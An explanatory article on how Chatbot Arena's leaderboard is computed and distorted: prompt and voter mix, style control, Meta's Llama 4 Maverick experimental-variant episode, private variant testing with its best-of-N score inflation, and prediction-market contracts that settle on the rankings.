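A's share of the votes falls to 50% when c, the share of coding prompts, is 6/14, or about 43%. Above that, B leads. If a third of the prompts are about coding, A wins 51.3% of the votes and leads by about 9 points on Arena's scale. If half are, A wins 49% and trails by about 7. Each change of ten percentage points in the share of coding prompts moves the gap between them by about 10 points, which is more than Carbon's lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November.

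Arena's prompts lean towards software. Of the 9.2 million votes on the text leaderboard, about 3.1 million were in the software and IT category and about 1.5 million, or a sixth, were in creative writing, according to Arena. If the leaderboard had only these two categories, and taking the scores at face value, creative writing would have to make up more than about 61% of prompts for Fable 5.2 to overtake Carbon. Based on these vote counts, it would make up about 33%.

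These shares depend on who visits Arena and which votes Arena decides to count. In May 2026, Arena added votes from converted direct chats, which shifted the mix towards coding. That shift would have helped B in the example.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports experiments in which adding prompts in a single language raised models by up to 15 places, and adding prompts of one kind, such as mathematical or creative ones, raised them by up to 14. Its examples are models in the middle of the table, where scores are so close that a small change in points can move a model many places.

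### Why one score per model isn't enough

In the example, A is about 42 points better than B on everyday prompts and 56 points worse on coding. A Bradley-Terry ranking with one score per model combines these into a single gap. When coding makes up a third of the prompts, that gap is 9 points, which implies that A wins 51.3% of votes against B on any prompt. This figure is right on average, but too low for everyday prompts and too high for coding. More votes would make the 9-point estimate more precise but wouldn't correct these errors.

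With three models, there may be no consistent order at all. Suppose a third of prompts are about writing, a third about coding and a third about research, and that voters always have these preferences:

| Kind of prompt | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | A | B | C |
| Coding | B | C | A |
| Research | C | A | B |

A beats B on writing and research, so it wins two thirds of their battles. B beats C on writing and coding, and C beats A on coding and research, both by the same margin. No set of scores can reproduce this preference cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

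The calculation still produces scores. If each pair meets equally often, all three models tie, since each wins half its battles. If A meets B twice as often as the other pairs meet, A gets more of its favorable battles and B more of its unfavorable ones. That schedule alone would make A the clear leader, about 23 points ahead of C, with C about 23 points ahead of B. Arena's weighting of battles should reduce this effect, but there would still be no correct order for the three models.

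The reversals between Arena's categories make cycles possible but don't prove that the leading models form one. A cycle among them would be hard to detect because their scores are so close.

### A separate ranking for every prompt

One remedy is to rank models separately for each kind of request, but narrow categories get too few votes. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, give the example of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, which accounted for only 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts. A stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, and they estimate that Arena would have to collect around a million votes across all topics to get that many. Ranking models on one kind of SQL query would take far longer.

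Their method has a language model predict the ranking instead. The researchers started with existing small models and replaced the part that produces text with one that produces a number for each competitor. They then trained the result on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes covering 130 models. Given a prompt, it estimates each competitor's Bradley-Terry strength on that prompt:

P(A beats B on this prompt) = e^a(prompt) / (e^a(prompt) + e^b(prompt))

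This is the usual formula, except that the strengths a and b now depend on the request. The system applies what it learns from votes on other database questions to a new one, so it doesn't need thousands of votes on each topic. It can also rank models for one person or company by predicting how they would do on each of that user's past prompts and then fitting a single ranking to all the predictions.

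The team tested the method on 41,507 votes held out of the training data. The overall leaderboard predicted these votes somewhat better than a coin toss, and the best prompt-by-prompt version beat the leaderboard by a margin several times larger. Knowing the request therefore improved predictions more than knowing the models' overall scores did, at least for the 34 models tested.

Frick and colleagues also built a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model predicted to answer it best. They entered it in Chatbot Arena as a single model from 19 to 27 January 2025, and it took first place, 25 points above the previous leader, an experimental Gemini model. Since the router only passed on other models' answers, the leader must have been losing to weaker models on prompts that a program could identify in advance.

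But a 25-point lead means winning only about 54% of votes against the former leader. Some of the gain may also come from matching each answer's style to what Arena's voters like, because the program learned from the same public that judged it. In February 2026 Arena released its own router, Max, which it says draws on more than 5 million votes.

### Who votes

The mix of voters can change the order in the same way as the mix of prompts. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026). They work at Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for studies, so they have a commercial interest in showing that recruited voters are better than volunteers.

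The HUMAINE study had 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain, drawn from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. They then chose an overall winner and compared the models on four other points, such as reasoning and communication style. The study covered 28 models, most of them from 2025.

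To turn these choices into a ranking, the researchers gave each model a general strength plus adjustments for each age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. They then weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the census population, so that groups overrepresented among the participants don't have too much influence on the result. Arena can't easily do the same because its voters are anonymous.

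Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, from the French developer Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in both countries.

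Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so some of these shifts are noise. But noise should affect comparisons by age, ethnicity and politics about equally, and models moved twice as far in the rankings between age groups as between ethnic or political groups. The age effect is therefore probably real. It may not be purely a difference in taste, because participants chose their own topics. If younger and older people asked about different things, their prompts explain part of the difference.

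The study's participants also showed much less interest in software than Arena's voters do. About 72% of their conversations were requests for information, 10.5% were about personal advice, and 2.4% were for technical assistance. By subject, health was the most common at 12.9%, followed by sports at 8.8% and technology at 8.1%. On Arena, a third of text votes fall under software and IT. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Being paid to chat for 15 minutes may also lead people to topics they wouldn't otherwise raise.

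Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the same complaint in 2025. He said that tests like Arena's are often skewed towards uses that aren't "what any normal person does in your product" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”*). Meta competes on the leaderboard, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but the HUMAINE figures suggest that he was right about the prompts.

Arena's agent users bring a different mix of tasks. In one week around the board's launch, they set 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 8.9% were fixing it. Research, planning, and work with images or video each made up between 10% and 11%. In most opening messages, users handed over a whole job instead of asking for advice. A model could move up the agent board by getting better at long jobs that almost nobody brings to an ordinary chat.

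### The case for an overall ranking

An overall ranking is still useful, partly because it uses the most votes. In December 2025, the leader of Arena's category for French prompts was a Baidu model with 179 votes and an interval of ±47 points. Its rank spread ran from 1 to 38, so it might not have been among the 30 best models for French. The overall table had many more votes per model and much narrower intervals.

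The overall table is also harder to cherry-pick. Arena publishes dozens of categories, and a developer that searches them all after the results are in has a good chance of finding one that it leads, if only by luck. Choosing the overall table beforehand removes that freedom, which is a good reason for betting contracts to name it.

The prompts are also varied and new, which gives some protection against models trained on memorized answers, though not against models trained to suit voters' tastes. Arena had counted 9,191,536 text votes on 18 November and added about 50,000 more by 22 November. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a catalogue entry for 128,287 Arena comparisons, notes that different pairs of models are almost never given the same prompt.

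Most people also don't want a different model for every question, and the router's modest lead supports using the overall ranking for them. The router chose a model for each prompt but won only about 54% of votes against the best single model. In November 2026, Carbon was in the top four in four of the five rankings compared above, while Fable 5.2 was first in three and below fifteenth in another. A software company choosing a coding agent should look at the agent board and the price, but the overall text ranking is a reasonable place to start for someone who wants one assistant for everyday conversation.

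## GPT-5 in August 2025: first with style control, not without it

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Arena, then still called LMArena, added it to the text leaderboard the same day. According to the newsletter of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the version with high reasoning effort took first place in every category. But two betting sites settled their contracts on the best AI model at the end of that month in Google's favor, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). Polymarket had asked which company would lead, while Kalshi, which offers contracts on individual models, settled on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

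Arena publishes two versions of its text leaderboard, which can have different leaders. The default version applies style control, a statistical adjustment that removes the estimated effect of length and formatting on votes. Under Polymarket's rules, which Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces, the winner was the company with the highest Arena score at noon Eastern Time on 31 August "with the style control off". On launch day, GPT-5 was first in the default version, which the market did not use.

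Arena had introduced style control a year earlier as an alternative view and later made it the default. Its changelog begins on 14 July 2025 and has no entry for the switch, so Arena probably made it before then. Arena had almost certainly switched by 26 August, when it announced that its search leaderboard would return to the ordinary Bradley-Terry calculation.

### A few hours of wrong prices

Google was the clear favorite before GPT-5 came out. In late July, traders in Polymarket's contract for that month put Google's chance at about 98%. A writer for the newsletter Generative AI had assumed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the obvious winner, and understood the price only after checking which leaderboard the contract used.

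The launch of GPT-5 briefly upset these prices. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) describes how Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, noticed that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favor GPT-5. He bet $4,500 on Gemini, waited until other bettors agreed with him, and made $10,000 by selling within hours. Raab doesn't explain the misreading, but given Polymarket's rules, style control is the likely cause.

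If McCoy made his $10,000 profit on that one purchase, his shares more than tripled in value. A share pays at most $1, so he must have bought at 31 cents or less, a price that implied at most about a 31% chance for Gemini.

Prices on Polymarket's OpenAI contract fit this account. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists the average prices that some traders paid. One paid 26.8 cents each for shares that would pay out if OpenAI lost, which implies about a 73% chance that OpenAI would win. Another paid 52 cents each for about 1,342 shares in an OpenAI win, which cost about $700 in total and ended up worthless. The prices are undated, so they don't show when OpenAI was the favorite, but it must have been at some point.

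A careful bettor could have seen in July that the ranking might depend on style control. The table compares the default leaderboard from late that month, as Generative AI showed it, with an ordinary Bradley-Terry calculation that LMArena ran on votes it released in July. OpenAI's best-placed model at the time was o3.

| Model | Developer | Default table | Without style control |
|---|---|---|---|
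| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 1463 | 1124 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 1454 | 1079 |
| ChatGPT-4o (March version) | OpenAI | 1443 | 1078 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 1432 | 1093 |

The two columns have different baselines, so only the gaps between models can be compared across them. Gemini led o3 by 9 points in the default table and by 45 without style control. Grok 4 trailed o3 by 22 points in the default table but led it by 14 without style control. The scores without style control come from a sample of about 140,000 votes, and Gemini's 45-point lead has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is far too small to explain the 36-point difference from the default table.

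Style control therefore seems to have raised o3's score relative to Gemini's by roughly 36 points. If GPT-5's answers were similar to o3's in length and formatting, GPT-5 could have led Gemini by 30 points in the default table but trailed it in the table that Polymarket used.

### How the adjustment works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control because the rankings looked wrong to many users. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, ranked level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though people who used both tended to think Claude was much better. LMSYS suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers.

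Chatbots format their answers with Markdown, a simple code that websites turn into headers, bold text and bulleted or numbered lists. For each battle, LMSYS counted the headers, bold passages and list items in both answers, and measured length in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. It then calculated the relative difference for each of the four features:

difference = (amount in A's answer − amount in B's answer) / (amount in A's answer + amount in B's answer)

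Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, it is 20/1020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, which are also 20 tokens apart, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled the features so that their effects could be compared.

The last step adds the four differences to the Bradley-Terry formula. If a and b are the strengths of the two models, then

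P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + s))

where

s = c₁ × length difference + c₂ × list difference + c₃ × header difference + c₄ × bold difference

The calculation finds the strengths and the four coefficients, c₁ to c₄, that together make the recorded votes most probable. A positive coefficient means that voters tend to favor the answer with more of that feature. The published scores are based on the strengths alone, so they estimate how each model would do if both answers always had the same length and formatting.

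LMSYS ran the calculation with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone, and got these coefficients:

| Feature | All four | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Length matters far more than the other style features. Its coefficient of 0.249 equals about 43 points on Arena's scale for each unit of difference. A unit is presumably one standard deviation, the usual choice for this kind of rescaling. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer would win about 56% of votes. One unit of extra list items would add only about 5 points.

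This is enough to reverse the order of two models. Suppose model B's answers are typically one unit longer than model A's, with similar formatting, and B wins 54% of their battles. B leads by 28 points on votes alone. Style control attributes about 43 points to length, which puts A ahead by about 15.

Style control also changes what a gap between two scores means. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points in the default table, which implied a 51% chance that Carbon would win a vote between them if their answers had the same length and formatting. The table without style control is a better guide to how often voters prefer Carbon's answers as the model actually writes them.

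### Which models moved in 2024

The first adjusted ranking moved several well-known models a long way. The table gives interval ranks, so models can share a place.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May version) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
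| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

With style control, the small models from OpenAI and xAI, which had been level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell well behind it. GPT-4o mini fell even further on hard prompts, from fourth to eleventh, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. These changes fit the user complaint that prompted the work, but they don't prove that the adjusted order was right, because LMSYS had no separate measure of quality to check it against. LMSYS also said that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose substantially, but in its own figures the model stayed sixth overall and rose from fourth to third on hard prompts.

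A model's rank also depends on which style features the leaderboard adjusts for. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained two places when LMSYS adjusted only for length, lost three when it adjusted only for formatting, and kept its rank when it adjusted for both. Whoever runs the leaderboard has to decide which features count as style, because the votes alone don't determine this.

### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added two more features, the number of emoji and the tone of the answers. To measure tone, LMArena had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate the chatbot's side of each conversation in one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. LMArena told the model to ignore the user's messages and the subject, so that a friendly answer about a sad topic would still count as positive.

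With these features included, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7, which had a plainer style, rose. Positive answers still had a clear advantage when Arena left length and formatting out of the calculation. Very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones.

Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative, and even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking a chatbot to insult them for fun and being disappointed when it stays polite. If that is right, an adjustment that treated a harsh tone as style would penalize a model for following the user's instructions.

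The win rates probably overstate the effect of tone, because Arena calculated them without adjusting for which models were involved. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. If the stronger models of early 2025 were also more cheerful, part of that lead came from their other strengths.

### Style as a distraction and as part of the answer

How an answer looks can mislead people. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji wrote answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji knew which answers were wrong because they had added the flaws themselves, whereas Arena usually can't know this about the answers its visitors see.

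Length and formatting can also make an answer more useful. A recipe is easier to follow as numbered steps, and a longer answer to a medical question may cover a side effect that a shorter one leaves out. A voter has good reason to prefer these answers, so an adjustment that discounts the preference removes some of the quality that the leaderboard should measure.

Ordinary votes can't show how much of the effect comes from each. The adjustment accounts for some models being better than others, since the formula includes a separate strength for each model. The coefficients therefore come mostly from variation between battles. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, the calculation attributes the extra wins to length. But the answer may have been longer because the model had more to say about that prompt. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the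 steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The length coefficient would then be too high, and models that regularly write fuller answers would lose points they had earned.

LMSYS's own coefficients contain a small example of this problem. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the calculation and 0.031 when it included length. Answers with many list items also tend to be long, so the higher figure included part of the effect of length. The coefficient for length could include part of the effect of completeness in the same way, but completeness is much harder to measure than length.

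Arena uses the same technique to correct for voters who favor the answer on the left. That correction is much less controversial because an answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality, whereas its length is part of the answer.

A randomized experiment could settle part of the question. Researchers would show the same answer to some voters with headers and bullet points and to others as plain paragraphs, then compare how often each version beat the same rival. Because the content would be identical, any difference would be due to formatting. Length would be harder to test, because making an answer much longer usually means adding information or padding, and voters may react differently to the two. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials and acknowledged that its analysis was only observational. Arena repeated this caveat for tone and emoji eight months later.

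The question matters most for first place because the leading models are often only a few points apart. Even a small error in the length coefficient could rank the wrong model first.

Arena responds to these objections by saying that both versions are informative. It describes style and sentiment control as ways to separate a preference into components such as tone, helpfulness and formatting, none of which it treats as illegitimate. It has published the full history of its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control, so anyone can check how much the setting matters. It took style control off the default search leaderboard because it found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

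This is a reasonable position, but Arena still had to choose a default, and most people never look at the other table. Using the adjusted version as the default reduces the reward for adding bullet points and padding, which developers can do easily. But style control only adjusts for the features in its formula, so a developer that can't gain from longer answers may still gain from more cheerful ones. The adjusted score also isn't a pure measure of ability, because it still includes some charm and may leave out formatting that is useful. Someone choosing an assistant for daily use will read its answers with all their formatting, and may learn more from the unadjusted table.

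### The two tables in 2026

The weekly tables from IT之家 use the default setting. A page on the model catalogue LLM Reference, also titled *Chatbot Arena*, labels its data "style control, default view". Its 28 October 2026 version lists Gemini 4 Carbon at about 1528 points. IT之家 listed Carbon at 1526 in mid-November and 1527 a week later.

On 24 November, DeFi Rate reported scores of 1539 for Carbon, 1528 for Argon and 1523 for Gemini 4 Neon in an article about contracts that use the table without style control. These scores were 8 to 12 points higher than those in IT之家's table for the week that had just ended. Carbon led Argon by 7 points with style control and 11 without it, so a bettor who looked at the wrong table in November would still have picked the right model.

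At the end of August 2026, the two tables had different leaders. In IT之家's table for the week of 31 August to 6 September, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points, as it had been the week before. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum effort setting (Opus 5 Max) was not in the top ten. Tenth place had 1492 points, so Opus 5 Max was at least 15 points behind Fable 5. But Kalshi's contract on the top model at the end of August settled on Opus 5 Max.

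A model whose answers are moderately longer than its rival's could easily make up 15 points when style control is off. At the 2024 coefficient, a 15-point gap corresponds to about a third of a unit of length, though the coefficient may have changed since then because Arena estimates it from the votes.

Both models belong to Anthropic, so Polymarket's contract on the leading company paid out the same way as it would have with style control. Polymarket also ran a smaller contract on the leading model, and its rules specified the table without adjustments. On 23 August 2026, Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* gave Opus 5 a 53% chance at high effort and 45% at maximum effort. Fable 5, which led Arena's default page, was not listed separately and fell under "Other", at 1.1%.

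## Llama 4 Maverick and the audit of private testing on Arena

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with publicly downloadable weights, and advertised a score of 1417 on Arena. That put it second on the text leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A week later, after Arena's visitors had voted on the downloadable version, that version ranked 32nd.

The high score belonged to a different model from the public one. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), attributed the 1417 points to "an experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* gives a fuller label, which described the version as optimized for conversation. Meta had therefore disclosed the difference, but only in a few words beside the score. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed that the ranked model was the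 public one.

### How the two versions differed

People who tried the released Maverick noticed that it didn't give the lively, emoji-filled answers they had seen on Arena. The experimental version also wrote longer answers with more formatting. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version fell from second place to fifth, with 1307 points, when Arena adjusted for style. Style therefore explains some of its success, but fifth place is still far above the released version's 32nd. Either the two versions also differed in ways that the adjustment didn't measure, such as tone, or the adjustment was too small.

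By 8 April LMArena had responded in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes, so that anyone could judge the style. It also promised to change its policies and to test the version that later came 32nd, which Meta had put on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model weights.

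Meta denied cheating and described the submission as normal experimentation, according to Shapiro. After the released model's poor result, Meta said it looked forward to seeing how developers would customize Llama 4. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, rejected a separate accusation that Meta had trained the models on benchmark test sets. He blamed their uneven quality on services that were still setting them up. Setup problems may explain some of the bad first impressions, but they don't explain the gap on Arena between the released model and the one Meta had entered, which was tuned for the voters.

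Real people had preferred the experimental version's answers without seeing its name, so the newsletter Interconnects went too far when its post *Llama 4* called the advertised results "fake". But the score was useless to anyone choosing a model, because Meta hadn't released the version that earned it. *The Llama 4 herd* mentioned the score in a sentence about Maverick's performance for its cost, which encouraged readers to apply it to the released model.

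The 32nd place is also a flawed measure of ability. At the time, Arena ranked some older Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and The Decoder noted that the differences in score were often marginal. On a composite index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the released Maverick was ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a little behind DeepSeek's V3. It did badly at following long stories, answering 28.1% of questions correctly on texts of 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Maverick was a reasonable, cheap model with some serious weaknesses, and neither Arena rank reflected that well.

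The experimental version had fallen to ninth without style control in the votes that LMArena released in July 2025, with 1067 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1124. Most of the models above it were newer, but it also trailed two that it had outranked in April, the March version of ChatGPT-4o by 11 points and Grok 3 by 4. Gaps that small could be chance, but they are also consistent with a launch score that was slightly too high.

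### Counting the private variants

At the end of April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants under code names in the months before the Llama 4 launch. Arena let developers test several variants at once and publish a score only for the one they released. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were by then judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores.

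Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said the project started after they noticed, in late 2024, that one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in few battles. They asked Arena why and learned during the discussions that some developers were testing many variants privately. Their co-authors came from universities including Princeton, Stanford and MIT, and from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

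The researchers' data covered about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 developers. Most of it came from Arena, including snapshots of the leaderboard from January 2024 to April 2025. But Arena's files left out battles involving private variants, so the researchers collected 5,864 battles of their own between January and March 2025, on average fewer than 100 a day. In each battle, their program asked the two models who they were and who had trained them, asked an easy question such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so these votes shouldn't have affected the ranking.

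The table shows how many private variants they found from each developer. The second column counts variants that appeared only on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images.

| Developer | Text leaderboard | Additional on vision |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun, xAI | 1 each | 0 |

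A model's answers about its own identity can be wrong. Routers that Arena was testing gave answers that named ChatGPT or a Google model, because such models wrote them. The researchers recognized the routers by their code names. Some of the evidence on Meta is also weak. Answers from "kronus" named Meta's Llama 73 times, but those from "unicorn-engine-4" and "unicorn-engine-7" did so only once each. Some Meta variants may also have been missed, because the answers from 14 more models didn't reveal a developer and a small daily sample will miss variants that Arena shows rarely. The number of Meta variants could be a few higher or lower without changing the conclusion.

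The period matters more because it included the run-up to Llama 4, when Meta had an unusual amount to test, so the table is a poor guide to how much each company tests in a normal year. Singh and colleagues give one hint that companies were already testing models in parallel before then. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another experimental Gemini model took first place the next day. Google is unlikely to have developed the second model within that week, so it probably had several candidates in testing.

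### Whether every developer had the same chance

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed six of the paper's claims, but not the count for Meta. LMArena denied that Arena favored certain companies. It said developers could submit as many public and private variants as they liked, as long as Arena had capacity, and that large laboratories submitted more because they developed more. It also said it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models, including vision models, since January 2025, two to three times as many as for laboratories such as OpenAI and xAI.

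Singh and colleagues answer that Cohere had never used private testing before this period, and that it submitted the variants to measure how much the practice helped. They also found no private variants from academic laboratories, and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. That conclusion is a guess, because a university group may have had only one model to test, or may not have wanted to test it privately.

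The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was secret. LMArena pointed out that it had published its rules on unreleased models on 1 March 2024, so private testing itself was no secret. But in the same response it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that all developers could test multiple variants, which the existing rules presumably didn't. The researchers were right that a developer could read the rules without learning that it was allowed to enter 27 candidates and publish one score. Because few people know this is allowed, it mostly benefits companies in regular contact with Arena.

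### Why the best of several scores is too high

Publishing only the best score would give a developer an advantage even if all the variants were equally good, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. The same applies to the highest score among several newcomers to the leaderboard.

Suppose a developer tests two equally good variants, and each score is either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal chances. There are four equally likely combinations. In three of them at least one score is 10 points too high, and in the fourth both are too low. The better score is therefore too high by an average of

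(10 + 10 + 10 − 10) / 4 = 5 points

Singh and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of variants and any kind of error. Let F(x) be the probability that a single variant scores x or less. The best of N independent scores is x or less only if all of them are, which has the probability F(x)^N. Whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1, F(x)^N is smaller than F(x), so the best score is more likely than a single score to be above x. The average gain is the area between the two curves:

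average gain = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

This is always positive if N is at least 2 and the scores vary at all.

The gain grows with the number of variants and the size of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score among ten equally good variants is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is about 15 points, or about twice Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead on the text leaderboard in November 2026.

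On Arena, a standard deviation of 10 points corresponds to a printed interval of about ±20, which a model reaches after about 1,200 votes. The table gives the average gain in points from publishing the best of several equally good variants.

| Variants tested | About 1,200 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 14.3 |

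More votes reduce the gain, but slowly. Even with the 4,262 votes Carbon had in November 2026, the best of seven equal variants would score about 7 points too high. This doesn't mean that Carbon got its lead this way. But the printed interval is calculated as if the developer had tested only one model, so a reader who doesn't know the number of variants can't correct for the gain.

LMArena and the paper nearly agree on the gain from testing equally strong variants. LMArena put it at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The paper gives 17.7 points for the same case by multiplying the standard deviation by √(2 ln N), where N is the number of variants. This formula gives an upper limit on the average gain and overestimates it when there are few variants. The exact average is 14.3 points, about halfway between the two figures.

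### From 15 points to 100

The first version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported a simulation in which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The main text of the revised version lowers this to about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box still has the old figure.

The simulated gains are larger because the variants in the simulation aren't equally good. Singh and colleagues gave each one its own true strength, drawn from a bell curve around 1200 points, since real candidates differ in their training data and settings. The scores then vary for two reasons, and the variances add up:

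total variance = variance of true strengths + variance of errors

The best of ten variants is still expected to score 1.54 standard deviations above average, but the standard deviation now includes both differences in true strength and sampling error. A gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the revised result, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, requires about 27. With 3,000 votes per variant, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of only 6.3 points, so nearly all the variation in either case comes from differences in true strength.

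LMArena objected that the researchers had picked this spread arbitrarily, and that it had nothing to do with Arena's policies or with real models. This was a fair criticism of the original figure, because a standard deviation of 65 points would mean that a developer's final candidates often differed by more than the 26 points between the first and tenth models on the leaderboard in November 2026. The revised spread is easier to believe but is still an assumption.

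LMArena's other, more important objection is that if variants truly differ, the one with the highest score is usually better, and helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. The selected variant's advantage comes from true strength and luck in proportion to their variances. In the revised simulation, with 3,000 votes per variant, errors account for about 6% of the total variance, so luck would contribute about 3 points of the 50-point gain. The other 47 would be a real improvement over the developer's average candidate.

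Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias and stress that it persists however many votes Arena collects. It persists because most of it isn't measurement error. If the developer releases the chosen variant and people can use it, the high score correctly describes how often its answers win votes.

Their argument works better as a complaint about fairness. In another simulation, a company with weaker models on average overtakes a competitor because it can try several variants while the competitor can submit only one. The leaderboard then correctly shows which released model wins more votes, but it is a weaker guide to which company is better at building models. Choosing a release by votes alone also has a drawback. Late candidates often have different strengths, and developers usually have to compromise across many tests when choosing between them. A developer that chooses by Arena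 score will get the candidate that suits Arena's voters, which may not be the best at anything else.

Meta used this kind of selection for Llama 4. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in its NeurIPS conference abstract, describes a provider that tested 27 private variants "before making one model public at the second position". Users also couldn't download the model that Meta had selected, so the defense that selection helps them find the best model fails here.

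### How quickly fresh votes correct the score

LMArena also argued that the part of the gain that comes from luck fades quickly, since Arena keeps collecting votes after the developer has made its choice. The new votes aren't biased by that choice. If the final score is roughly an average over all votes, then

remaining excess = original excess × private votes / (private votes + fresh votes)

At the time, Arena announced a pre-tested model once it had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. The best of ten equally strong variants would have started with a score about 12 points too high. That excess would have fallen to 6 points after another 2,000 votes, and to just over 1 point after 18,000.

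This is a good answer for someone choosing a model months after its release. It is less reassuring for people who rely on launch-day announcements or bet on contracts that end a few weeks later. An excess of 6 points after 4,000 votes is almost as large as Carbon's lead in November 2026.

LMArena proposed marking a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The ten-variant threshold was too generous, because by the same calculation, a developer that tested exactly ten would have had a score 12 points too high that was not marked as provisional.

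### A live test with twin models

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tested whether selection works on the real site by submitting two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1069 points and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

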